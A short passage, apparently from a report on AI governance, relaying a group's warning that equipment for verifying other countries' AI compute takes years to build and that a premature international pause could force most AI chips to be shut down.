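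Work on equipment for checking on other countries has to start even earlier, since the equipment takes years to develop and neither side can borrow it from the other. The group warns that if a crisis forced an international pause before the equipment was ready, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.
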